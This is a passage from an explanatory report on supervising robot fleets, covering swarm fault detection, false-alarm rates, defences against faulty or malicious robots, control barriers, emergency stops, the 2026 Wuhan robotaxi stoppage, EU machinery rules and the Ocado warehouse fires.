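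O'Keeffe's method scored perfectly at detecting sudden, complete motor failure, while the 2017 method scored 0.80 to 0.85. O'Keeffe calls this comparison informal because the swarms differed in size and task.

Other recent methods change what the robots compare. In *SyncSBC* (2026), each robot estimates how likely it is to be out of step with the majority. The method flagged one robot that researchers had halted while the others spread out, and two robots running different control programs from the rest. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) trains a neural network to estimate how likely a robot's movement is, given the positions of the others. Its tests included simulations and hardware experiments.

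### Detecting a mission that went wrong

A team can also fail its mission even when every robot moves normally. For example, a team that has to inspect a gas valve before opening a door may do both tasks smoothly but in the wrong order. Salanova, Roche and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise such runs, which they call spurious (*High-Level Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning And Spurious Behavior Detection*, 2025).

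All the data came from software. Each mission began as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and time. The formula was converted into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as events occur, and each robot's possible moves had a net of their own. A program then chose at random among the permitted moves until the team had completed the mission, so every normal run followed the rules. A separate simulator supplied realistic travel times.

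To produce spurious runs, the researchers changed the formula, for example by reversing the order of two visits. For one set, they instead changed the travel times and the number of robots a place could hold. If a run with a changed formula still satisfied the original mission, they relabelled it as normal.

The network is a transformer, the type of model behind most chatbots. It takes as input every action in a run, including which robot moved, where the move started and finished, and how long it took. It estimates the probability that the whole run is spurious. Each experiment used sets of 2,000 runs, with a tenth of the data kept for the final test. Normal and spurious runs were balanced, so guessing would be right about half the time.

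| Fault in the mission | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden zone | 99.6% |
| Abnormal timing or too many robots in one place | 91.3% |
| Visiting places in the wrong order | 88.3% |
| Visiting places one after another instead of together | 82.6% |
| Changing one round of a repeated route | 80.7% |
| Mixing two routes that exclude each other | 78.3% |
| Entering an area before meeting a condition | 66.8% |

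The formula determines the right answer for every row except the second, so an ordinary program that checked the original formula against an accurate log would make no mistakes on those rows, even in the last case, where the network was wrong a third of the time. The network is more useful for abnormal timing, because no formula in the experiment defines it.

Salanova and colleagues also retrained the network for each type of fault, but an operator doesn't know in advance which fault will occur. The network works only on finished runs, so it could help sort logs from past missions but not stop a mission in progress. It can't identify which robot went wrong or when. The researchers tested it only in simulation.

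### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose software checks each of 1,000 robots every second and raises one false alarm per 10,000 checks. In an hour it makes 3.6 million checks and raises 360 false alarms. If two real faults occur in that hour and the software catches both, only 2 of the 362 alarms are real, or about 0.6 percent. Reviewing all 362 alarms at 15 seconds each would take about 90 minutes of work for every hour of operation.

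The detector correctly classifies healthy robots 99.99 percent of the time, but real faults are so rare that almost all its alarms are false. A test with equal numbers of normal and faulty cases hides this problem. Salanova and colleagues' figures for abnormal timing and crowding suggest that the network wrongly flagged about 9 percent of normal runs. If only one run in 100 were faulty, about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

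One remedy is persistence, raising an alarm only if a robot fails several checks in a row. Requiring two failed checks would reduce false alarms from 360 an hour to about one every 28 hours if they were independent, but they rarely are. For example, a dusty sensor that gives a bad reading now will probably give another a second later. The table assumes each false alarm has an even chance of recurring at the next check, so the 360 form about 180 runs. It counts each run once and assumes real faults persist.

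| Failed checks required in a row | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 1% | None |
| 2 | 90 | 2% | 1 second |
| 3 | 45 | 4% | 2 seconds |
| 10 | 0.35 | 85% | 9 seconds |

Requiring ten failed checks makes the alarms believable, but a robot moving at Erith's top speed of eight metres a second would travel 72 metres during the added delay. Tarapore and colleagues found that lengthening the period over which their robots assessed a neighbour always reduced false alarms but slowed detection. They recommend a short period where a faulty robot could be catastrophic and a longer one where unnecessary repairs are the greater concern. One fleet could use both, with a quick check for robots near people and a slower one for worn motors.

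Waiting for a fault to persist also hides faults that come and go. A loose cable that fails for one second at a time would never fail ten checks in a row. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) handles these faults by sending data through backup routes as well as the main one. A statistical test then checks whether the data from the main route fits a fault better than normal operation.

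Grouping combines alarms that probably have the same cause. If 40 robots slip on a wet floor, the supervisor should get one message about the aisle instead of 40 about wheels. Grouping can also filter out chance events. Suppose the 1,000 robots work in 50 zones, and software sends a zone alert only if at least two robots there raise alarms in the same ten-second period. If the original 360 false alarms are independent and evenly spread, they will produce only about four false zone alerts an hour. Because the software has to wait for the period to end, an alert can come up to ten seconds after the second alarm.

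This filter would ignore a single broken robot, however many alarms it raised. Operators therefore need one rule to flag a robot whose alarms persist and another to flag problems shared by several robots. Neither rule is enough to determine whether an alarm calls for an immediate stop. Automatic safety systems may have to make that decision before a supervisor has read the alarm.

### When every robot is wrong

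Suppose an update shifts every robot's map by two metres. All the robots turn too early at the same junction, so peer comparison detects nothing unusual. If one robot missed the update, it would turn in the right place but be the only one flagged, and a supervisor who trusted the detector would remove the only robot with a correct map.

O'Keeffe's experiments show the same effect with worn robots. When up to five of ten robots were wearing out at once, the method raised few false alarms about motors. With six or more, it raised more false alarms, particularly when it used its library of past faults, and it detected slightly fewer real faults. The worn robots made one another's behaviour look normal, and the healthy minority could look abnormal. In another test, the condition of some robots' motors suddenly fell by a third. When most of the swarm was affected, the method usually treated the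 damaged robots as normal.

Tolerating changes that affect the whole fleet can be useful. If rain slows every robot, a detector that adapts will not raise an alarm about each one. But the rain might also make it unsafe to continue, and comparing robots with each other can't distinguish a harmless shared change from a dangerous one.

Detecting a shared fault requires evidence that the fault hasn't affected, such as a ceiling camera's view of the robots or the previous week's trip times. If the fleet's shared map has shifted, for example, the robots' own models might not help, because they may rely on that map. A rule against entering a closed aisle could fail for the same reason.

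Operators can also preserve a healthy comparison group by introducing an update gradually. If 50 of the 1,000 robots receive the new map first and complete a fifth fewer trips than the others on similar routes, the operator can withdraw the map before the rest receive it. A gradual update takes longer, and it doesn't help with problems such as power cuts or floods, which affect robots with and without the update.

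### Robots that report false data

A robot may also send false reports because of a broken sensor, a programming error or an attack. Researchers call a robot "Byzantine" if it departs from its intended behaviour for any of these reasons. Peer comparison is vulnerable to such robots if it relies on their reports. Even in the 2017 method, robots partly rely on a neighbour's own report of how sharply it is turning.

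Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested a defence on up to 24 physical robots. The robots had to estimate the share of white tiles on a floor, which was 25 percent. Each robot kept a copy of a blockchain, a shared record designed so that no single robot could alter it. A program stored in that record combined the robots' estimates.

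Each robot spent tokens to send a report, and earned tokens only if the report was close to the group's estimate. All robots also received an allowance, but less and less often. Robots that kept sending false reports therefore ran out of tokens and lost their influence.

When 9 of the 24 robots always reported zero, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average of 15 accurate reports and 9 zeros would be 15.6 percent, which is 9.4 points too low. The defence worked about as well in simulation with random false reports, and the error stayed below 3 points with up to 120 simulated robots, a quarter of them Byzantine. But the swarm took longer to agree when there were more false reports. In one simulated run, two honest robots also earned much less than the others because their first estimates were poor.

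These results depend on fixed membership, a majority of honest robots, and false reports that followed simple patterns. They also depend on a constant share of white tiles that every robot could measure. Like the message filter that Mitchell and colleagues tested, the defence would work less well for something that only one robot had seen.

Related defences have similar limits. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) lets robots accuse one another and build a shared blocklist, but it assumes fixed membership and unforgeable identities. Without these conditions, one attacker could pose as ten robots and outvote the honest ones. In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024), robots combined their learned models in batches of seven. The defence reliably penalised up to three malicious robots, but not four, which could form a majority of the seven. Five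 or more were likely to gain tokens.

In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tested the 2023 defence in a simulated swarm that robots could join during a task. The swarm started with four honest and four Byzantine robots, and only honest ones joined later. By then, the false reports had pulled the group's estimate towards zero. The program accepted only reports within 10 percentage points of that estimate, so it rejected the newcomers' correct answer of about 25 percent. Byzantine robots could also defeat the defence by always reporting 9 points below the group's estimate, just inside the limit.

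Zakir and colleagues let the robots vote on which members to remove. Each robot submits a list of suspects, and the program removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots can't vote until they have supplied a set number of valid estimates, and a cap on how many can join after each removal limits how fast an attacker can add robots.

The length of the probation period made a large difference. In one simulated test, Byzantine robots kept joining a swarm of 12 honest robots, including two more after every removal. When newcomers could vote after one valid estimate, they took over the swarm and voted out honest robots. When they needed ten valid estimates, the Byzantine share still reached as much as 80 percent, but it fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, after the researchers had stopped adding Byzantine robots. One demonstration of each setting with eight physical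 robots showed broadly similar changes in swarm size.

The method still removed some honest robots, especially when the Byzantine ones lied subtly. Each robot keeps its criteria for suspicion private so that attackers can't learn how to stay just inside them. A supervisor checking why the swarm expelled an honest robot would therefore find the votes in the shared record, but not the reasons for them.

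## Automatic safety limits and stop commands

In simulations by Tarapore and colleagues, a robot swarm took an average of 51 seconds to identify a faulty robot, but two robots on a collision course may have only two seconds before they crash. Only software that acts without waiting for a diagnosis or a person can prevent a crash that quickly. The software can keep each robot within fixed limits or stop it. Stopping a robot in the wrong place creates a new danger, as happened in Wuhan, China, in March 2026, when at least 100 driverless taxis stopped in traffic.

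### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance puts a simple, checked program between a complex controller and the robot's motors. When the controller proposes an action, a monitor predicts whether that action would take the robot past a safety limit, or so close to the limit that the robot could no longer avoid crossing it. If the action passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a checked fallback, such as braking, takes over.

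Suppose a warehouse carrier drives towards a closed door at 4 metres a second. It can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 4 metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the carrier covers 0.4 metres between checks. With 4.5 metres left, the controller proposes to keep going. That would leave 4.1 metres, so the monitor allows it. At the next check, keeping going would leave only 3.7 metres, so the monitor rejects the proposal, and the fallback applies the brakes. The carrier stops 10 centimetres from the door.

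The monitor only compares two distances, so its check doesn't depend on how the controller generated the proposal to continue. Engineers can test that comparison thoroughly even if the controller is a neural network that nobody can test fully. They can also replace the controller without repeating the tests, as long as the brakes and sensors stay the same. The rules engine in *GURU* applies the same principle to teams of aircraft.

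A supervisor has no part in these decisions as they happen, but should see how often the fallback takes over. If one carrier's fallback brakes 50 times an hour and the other carriers' fallbacks brake twice, that carrier's controller is probably faulty, even if the carrier has never hit anything.

### Control barriers

A monitor that switches between full speed and full braking would make robots in a busy aisle stop and start constantly. A control barrier slows them gradually instead. For two robots, let *h* be the spare gap, meaning the distance between them minus the smallest distance allowed. The robots are safe as long as *h* is not negative. The barrier condition is:

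d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The spare gap may shrink no faster than *γ* (gamma) times its current size. A larger *γ* lets the robots start slowing down later. When the spare gap reaches zero, it must not shrink at all, so robots that start safe stay safe.

Suppose the smallest distance allowed is 1 metre and *γ* is 0.5 per second. The controllers propose driving robots A and B straight at each other, A at 3 metres a second and B at 1. The software finds the permitted speeds that give the smallest sum of squared changes from the proposed ones, which splits any cut equally between the robots.

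| Distance apart | Spare gap | Fastest approach allowed | Robot A's speed | Robot B's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m | 10 m | 5 m/s | 3 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 7 m | 6 m | 3 m/s | 2.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 3 m | 2 m | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s | −0.5 m/s |

At 11 metres the software changes nothing. At 3 metres, robot B has to back away because robot A's controller calls for more speed. If nothing else intervened, A would eventually drive B backwards along the corridor at nearly 1 metre a second without touching it, and every command would satisfy the condition.

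*The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory where outside researchers run their own programs on real robots. To protect the robots, a layer of control barriers adjusts each program's commands more than 30 times a second. In one experiment, ten small wheeled robots swapped positions with the layer switched on, and the commands had to meet one condition for each of the 45 pairs of robots. A related paper, *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016), shows four robots doing the same and explains that the layer changes commands only as much as the safety conditions require.

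The example in the table assumes that robots can change speed instantly. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, added limits on acceleration, so that a heavy robot starts slowing earlier than an agile one. They also let robots estimate how a neighbour moves without being told. They tested the method in simulation and on four physical robots, one Magellan Pro and three Khepera IIIs. These tests show the calculation runs fast enough on real machines, but a few laboratory robots are a much simpler case than a warehouse with hundreds of carriers and people walking between them.

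### What the guarantee assumes

*The Robotarium* calls its safety layer provably collision-free. The proof uses a mathematical model of the robots, so it applies to real robots only as far as the model's assumptions about sensing, braking and delay hold.

If the positioning system places each of two robots half a metre further from the other than it really is, the true gap is a metre smaller than the calculated one. Designers can allow for an error of known size by increasing the minimum distance. They can't do the same for an object that no sensor detects, because no condition in the software covers it. If every robot's map has shifted the same way, the calculated distances between robots are still correct, but the distances to walls and doors are wrong.

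Braking may also be weaker than the model assumes. A robot that normally brakes at 2 metres per second squared but manages only 1 on a wet floor needs 8 metres instead of 4 to stop from 4 metres per second. Delays also reduce the distance left for stopping. Two robots approaching each other, each at 4 metres per second, get 27 centimetres closer in a thirtieth of a second. If their positions arrive half a second late, they are already 4 metres closer than the software calculates.

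People are harder to allow for because they don't run the software. A barrier can split the required slowing between two robots, but with a pedestrian the robot has to make the whole adjustment, and the person can still walk into it after it has stopped.

### Robots that are safe but stuck

Suppose both controllers in the corridor propose moving forward at 2 metres a second. The software slows the robots equally until they are almost still, a metre apart. They stay there because each robot's goal is behind the other robot, the permitted command closest to "forward" is "stop", and neither controller has proposed reversing. This is a deadlock, in which every robot obeys every limit but none can make progress.

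Deadlocks can involve any number of robots. For example, four carriers at a crossroads may each wait for the one on their right, while 40 more queue behind them. A monitor that counts broken limits would miss this because no robot has broken one. A measure of the whole fleet, such as completed trips, would reveal the problem, as would a timer that tracks how long each robot has been waiting.

The remedy has to come from outside the barrier. Designers can make every robot pass on the right by default, let a central planner decide which robot reverses, or have robots request human input after standing still for, say, 20 seconds. Loosening the safety limit might also free the robots, but it would remove the protection where they are packed most tightly.

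### How far robots travel before they stop

Two robots approach head-on at 4 metres a second each, and both can brake at 2 metres per second squared. If *v* is the speed of each robot, *t* the delay before braking starts and *b* the braking rate, the distance they need between them is:

distance = 2 × (*v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ 2*b*)

| Delay before braking | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while braking | Distance needed |
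|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 8 m | 8 m |
| Half a second | 4 m | 8 m | 12 m |
| Three seconds | 24 m | 8 m | 32 m |

A half-second delay is plausible for a command that crosses a network. Three seconds is a fast response for a person, close to the average for drivers asked to take over a single car. When a person has to order the stop, the robots travel three quarters of their stopping distance while waiting for the decision, so better brakes would help little. Lower speed reduces both the distance travelled while waiting and the braking distance. At 2 metres a second, the robots would need 14 metres to stop with the human delay and 2 metres with no delay.

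Given these figures, robots that detect each other only 15 metres apart have to brake automatically, because no supervisor could react in time. A person's stop command is useful for problems that develop more slowly, such as robots starting to enter an aisle where someone is repairing a shelf.

### One robot, a zone or the whole fleet

A supervisor who decides to stop something also has to choose how much of the fleet to stop.

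| What stops | What the supervisor has to know | Main cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | Which robot is at fault | Little lost work | Other robots keep moving towards it |
| A zone | Where the trouble is | Queues at the edges | A robot that has misjudged its position may not stop |
| The whole fleet | Only that something is wrong | All work stops | Every robot stops wherever it happens to be |

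Stopping one robot may not even protect that robot. Suppose the two robots in the example are 12 metres apart and only A receives the command. A travels 4 metres in the two seconds it takes to stop. B travels 8 metres in the same time and hits A, unless B's own sensors make it brake.

A zone stop avoids this by halting every robot near the problem, and warehouses already use access zones to let people onto the floor. The software also has to turn back robots that are about to enter the zone. The zone's edge should be at least 6 metres from the person inside, so that a robot moving at these speeds can stop before reaching them, even with a half-second delay.

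Stopping the fleet takes the least thought, which makes it the best choice when the supervisor can't tell what is wrong. It also takes the most work to recover from. If one person has to check each of 500 robots for 30 seconds before it restarts, the checks take more than four hours. A supervisor who knows this may hesitate to press the button, so a quick and safe restart procedure also makes supervisors more willing to stop the fleet when they should.

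### When the command doesn't reach every robot

Suppose a supervisor broadcasts a stop command to 500 robots and each has a 99 percent chance of receiving it. On average, five robots keep going. If the losses are independent, the chance that all 500 stop is less than 1 percent, and sending the command three times would raise that chance to 99.95 percent. But a robot behind a steel rack may well miss all three.

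Engineers can design a robot to move only while it keeps receiving a permission signal, so that it stops if the signal is lost. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's law on machine safety, similarly requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time.

Shortening that time makes robots stop sooner but causes more unnecessary stops. Suppose the signal goes out ten times a second and robots stop after missing five in a row, a delay of half a second, as in the middle row of the stopping table. If each robot misses 1 percent of signals at random, a fleet of 500 will have one unnecessary stop about every 23 days. If robots stop after missing two signals in a row, the delay falls to a fifth of a second, but some robot will stop unnecessarily every two seconds. Real radio losses come in bursts, so both settings would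 cause more unnecessary stops than calculated here.

VDA 5050 sets the limit by distance instead. A robot that loses its connection keeps driving to the end of its released route before it stops, and it can't receive a stop command on the way. In either design, each robot needs its own sensors and brakes to avoid a collision when some of its neighbours have stopped and others haven't.

Reversing the logic also means that a network fault stops the entire fleet. Whether this is acceptable depends on where the robots are.

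### Where a robot can safely stop

A safe state is the condition a robot should enter when it fails or receives a stop command. On a warehouse floor, this usually means standing still with the brakes on, because the floor is flat, the operator controls who enters, and the vehicles nearby belong to the same fleet. Exceptions include a robot holding a heavy load above a walkway or blocking a fire exit.

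On a road, a stationary car is an obstacle. A driver who comes up behind it at 60 kilometres an hour and takes two seconds to react will travel 33 metres before starting to brake. The safe state is therefore parked out of traffic, and the car may have to drive several hundred metres to get there after something has gone wrong. An elevated road may have no shoulder, so the car would have to reach the next exit. Its sensors, steering and enough of its map have to keep working without outside help until it parks. Stopping in the lane makes sense only if the car can no longer drive safely.

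A multi-rotor drone can hover, but only until its battery runs low. It can fly home if it knows its position and has enough charge, or land where it is if the ground below is clear. Cutting the motors is a last resort. The choice is harder with a group, because 100 drones returning to the same landing spot could collide, so each needs its own height and place to land. Military designers must also decide what a drone should do when it loses radio contact in combat.

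The EU regulation allows for such differences. An emergency stop has to halt the danger as quickly as possible without creating further risks, and machines don't need one if it wouldn't reduce the risk. The regulation also treats emergency stops as a backup to other protection, not a substitute for it.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The Chinese technology company Baidu runs a driverless taxi service in Wuhan called Apollo Go. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March that its cars were blocking roads. In a statement early the next day, the police attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure and reported no injuries. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) adds that the cause was still under investigation. A traffic officer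 said in a video published by the news outlet The Paper that at least 100 cars were involved.

The police account establishes that many cars stopped in the road and couldn't move, but "system failure" could mean a fault in the cars, the network or Baidu's central computers.

The journalist Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. A 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. After about half an hour, an automated voice message attributed the stop to a "network issue". The doors opened, but the passenger stayed inside because of passing traffic. Videos appeared to show other drivers rear-ending stopped cars.

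Passengers' experiences of trying to reach a person varied widely. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that one passenger got through about ten seconds after pressing the SOS button. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that another passenger told reporters the system cut off several SOS calls and it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service.

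Most later accounts give a lost connection as the explanation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. By July, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) was presenting this as fact. In its account, 80 to 100 cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a "minimum-risk strategy" that made them stop where they were. It names no investigator or document as its source.

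The theory fits the simultaneous stops and the message about the network, but it is harder to reconcile with the account of the passenger on the Third Ring Road, who said the car pulled off the main carriageway after the SOS system responded. The car could evidently still drive, and it may still have been able to receive instructions. It may have regained its connection, or the fault may have been in the central software while the radio link worked. Finding out which would require Baidu's logs.

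If the later accounts are right, the cars followed a rule that is reasonable for one car with a broken radio but dangerous when 100 cars lose contact together. In the San Francisco blackout, cars waited in a queue for human answers, but in Wuhan the fault may have cut them off from the people who could have helped. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Without a connection, each car would have to find a stopping place and drive there using only its onboard systems.

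### Findings and new rules in China

On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities had begun investigating the cause and would publish their findings. When FintecDaily reviewed the case on 5 September, it reported no official findings, and Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed.

The regulators acted without waiting for a public explanation. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide a few weeks after the failure. Companies couldn't add cars, start new tests or expand to more cities. In July, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that authorisations had resumed. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Momenta obtained a licence to test in Shenzhen.

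Apollo Go had stopped taking passengers anywhere in Wuhan on 1 April. It returned to outlying districts in August. In one of them, Caidian, users could place orders but waited a long time without a car accepting them. Keeping to quieter roads away from the centre reduces the harm another mass stop would do, but it doesn't show that the cars would now stop in safer places.

On 4 August, China also released a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Chi (2026), in *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, reports that it specifies when a car must begin a minimum-risk strategy and how the car must carry it out. The driving system must also be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Baidu's Apollo business helped draft the standard. An earlier version dates from September 2024, so the Wuhan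 failure can't have prompted the standard, though it may have influenced the final text.

The most relevant provision, in a draft standard completed in June, requires a car whose connection is unstable or whose remote help fails to find a reasonable course of action using its own systems, according to 数智研究社. That would rule out leaving the problem to remote staff. Much depends on how testers interpret "reasonable", since a company could argue that stopping in the lane qualifies. The standard also requires an override that deactivates the system, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), but this wouldn't move a car that has already stopped on an elevated road.

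### What the EU will require of supervisors

The EU regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and includes rules for supervising robots. It covers what it calls autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that can perform all their essential safety functions in their working area without constant operator involvement. A warehouse carrier is a typical example. The regulation excludes machinery built for military use, as well as road vehicles and aircraft that other EU laws cover, so it wouldn't apply to a robotaxi fleet like the one in Wuhan.

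It defines the supervisory function as a way to watch such machines remotely, though not continuously, receive alerts from them and give them a limited set of orders. Where this function is relevant, manufacturers have to meet these conditions:

- The supervisor can order a machine only to stop, to start, or to move to a safe position and safe state.
- The system accepts these orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device, and the machine's protective devices are working.
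- The supervisor receives a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, with alerts about present or imminent danger that requires intervention.
- The machine cannot operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

The machine's own control system must still perform its safety functions when a supervisor gives an order. A remote start command can't switch off the brakes that protect a worker standing in front of the machine. The machine must also work inside a protected enclosure, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it.

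Applying these rules to a large fleet raises difficulties. Read literally, the visibility condition covers orders to stop as well as start, so a failed camera could block a remote stop when the supervisor most wants one. The separate emergency stop, which must be available at all times, reduces this problem. In linked machines, the emergency stop must also stop related equipment that would be dangerous if left running.

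The section on supervision sets no limit on how many machines one person may oversee. A screen that shows 500 robots accurately might satisfy the wording, even though drone pilots in the *FleetScape* tests knew much less about the state of their drones when they had ten than when they had five. Under another provision, designers should avoid monitoring that requires long periods of concentration. That supports supervision by exception, provided the alerts are reliable.

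The ban on operating without an active supervisory function works like a permission signal, in that robots must stop when they lose it. If one server provides that function for a whole warehouse, its failure has to stop every robot. This is normally safe on a warehouse floor, but on a road the same rule could cause another incident like the one in Wuhan.

The regulation also covers machine learning. Control systems that keep changing their own behaviour must not take a machine beyond its defined task and space. Manufacturers must make it possible to record the safety decisions of such systems' software and to keep the data for a year, solely to demonstrate compliance if a national authority asks.

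Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that protection for workers remains incomplete. In May 2026, the EU took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules in its AI Act, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the machinery regulation. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, leaving the driver with no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Under the current text, the authorities might have a record, but the relevant provision would not give the driver a right to see it.

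## Evidence from warehouses

A warehouse is the easiest place to oversee a robot fleet because the operator has a map of every lane, controls who comes in, runs the radio network and can usually leave a stopped robot where it is. Ocado's warehouse in Andover, in southern England, was a highly controlled environment of this kind. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) describes robots moving on top of two storage grids, each about 120 by 80 metres, which were not built for people to enter. The building also had a private mobile data network.

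These conditions remove many of the problems the taxis had in San Francisco and Wuhan, such as other traffic and passengers stranded on a main road. Some dangers remain. Two of Ocado's warehouses have caught fire, and on many warehouse floors people sometimes have to walk where the robots drive.

### How Ocado's grid works

Ingenia reported in 2020 that Ocado's Erith warehouse had two grids, one chilled and one not, with over 1,700 robots on each. The robots lower a grabber to lift bins from stacks up to 21 deep.

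A robot may move only to a square that the control system has cleared for it. As it leaves a square, it sends a notice that the square is free. Suppose robot A breaks down on a square that robot B is due to cross half a second later. A never sends the notice, so the square stays closed and B has to wait or take another route.

The rule counts a square as occupied if no notice arrives, which is the safe assumption. It still works only if each notice is true and each robot stops where it should. Robots at Erith pass so closely that one slightly outside its square could hit a neighbour even if the software has cleared both moves correctly.

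Ocado built its own radio system to carry these messages. It uses the same technology as 4G phones and divides time and frequencies into slots. Each robot has a slot that no other robot can use, and the system can assign extra slots to a robot that has more to send. One robot's burst of messages therefore can't crowd out another's notice that a square is free.

The robots on a grid together generated about five million data points a second. New software was due to raise message traffic to around two billion a day, or 23,000 a second, so people rely on programs to read it. A machine-learning system analyses the data to monitor the robots and predict which ones need maintenance. Staff can then take a robot off the grid for repair while the others do its work.

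Engineers also use a digital twin, a virtual copy of the grid. They test new control software on it before deployment and replay recorded data to find the cause of a problem. This is mostly the slower, systemic kind of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe. Ingenia's account doesn't cover what a shift supervisor sees live or which alarms need a person to respond.

### The Erith fire, July 2021

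On the afternoon of Friday 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at Erith after what Ocado described as a collision between three robots. The trade magazine The Grocer reported that 15 fire engines and 100 firefighters attended, and that around 800 staff had left the building by the time the crews arrived. Nobody was hurt, and crews were still damping down hot spots early on Saturday.

Ocado put the damage at less than 1 percent of the grid and credited "planned fire attenuation measures". The sprinklers came on, and the company expected to resume operations within days. The site normally handled about 150,000 orders a week, and Ocado had to cancel thousands of orders or send them to other warehouses.

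Neither The Grocer nor Bateman's *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* explains why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire. The software may have cleared two robots for the same space, but a failed brake, a damaged wheel or an object on the rails could also cause a collision, so the public record doesn't show a coordination fault. The collision does show that the clearance system can't prevent every collision, although Ingenia had reported a year earlier that the system ensured robots didn't collide even if one broke down.

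Ocado's logs could narrow down the cause. If they show that two of the robots had clearance for the same square at the same time, engineers should look for a software fault. If every clearance was correct, they should examine the robots, the rails and the notices the robots sent.

### The Andover fire, February 2019

The fire service published a much fuller account of the earlier fire at Andover. Its investigators had access to Ocado's security camera footage, which shows how the fire started and spread.

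| Time on 5 February 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:41 | An electrical arc starts a fire as a robot charges |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers come on |
| During the staff's attempts to fight the fire | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes |
| About an hour after the fire started | Staff, finding the fire still burning, turn the sprinklers back on and call the fire service |

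BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* reports that a fault in a battery charging unit set fire to a robot's plastic lid. The robots' coordination did not cause the fault, and a command to stop the fleet would not have prevented it.

The building's air-sampling fire detection system did not work as designed, so the fire burned for about half an hour before anyone knew about it. Engineers then tried to put it out themselves, which delayed the emergency call by another half hour. The fire grew significantly during the five minutes when the sprinklers were shut down, and Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority considers the shutdown a significant factor in the sprinklers' failure to control it.

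By the time firefighters arrived, the fire was deep inside a grid packed with fuel, where they could not reach it. The building was a total loss after four days. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), a follow-up report to the authority, concludes that the fire crews could not have saved the building, given the earlier delay and the sprinkler shutdown. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* reports that Ocado put the cost at £100 million.

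Under the four tests of adequate oversight, the staff failed to get evidence of the fire in time and then made it worse. Sprinklers are an automatic safety system, like the fallback that brakes a robot, and people at Andover were able to override them while the danger remained. An operator could require independent evidence that the danger has passed, such as a falling temperature, before anyone can switch off such a system.

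Keeping people out of the grid protected workers from moving robots, but it also meant fewer people could notice smoke and firefighters had no way in. Monitoring the robots is not enough in such a building, because a fire can spread among the bins without any robot reporting a fault. Logistics Manager's *Ocado fire caused by battery charger fault* reports that only the chilled grid had heat sensors and that Ocado planned to add them to the unchilled one. It also reports that Ocado had used this type of charger only at Andover.

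The loss at Erith was much smaller, but the fires had different causes and broke out at different times of day in different buildings, so comparing them can't show whether Ocado had solved the problem or which precautions reduced the loss.

### Amazon's DeepFleet models

Amazon has published more about predicting robot traffic than about supervising it. *DeepFleet* is a set of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Its training data came from storage floors, where robots carry shelves to workstations, and sorting floors, where they carry packages to chutes. The data includes each robot's position, heading and goal, and whether it is carrying anything.

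Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains why the company uses a trained model instead of simulating the floor, even though it knows what software the robots run. Simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, and the fleet already uses all the available computing time to improve its plans. A trained model can forecast traffic much faster.

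The researchers tried four designs:

- The robot-centric model considers one robot at a time, with its 30 nearest neighbours and nearby objects and floor locations. It predicts the robot's next action, such as moving forward, turning or waiting.
- The robot-floor model also predicts each robot's next action, but it takes in the whole floor.
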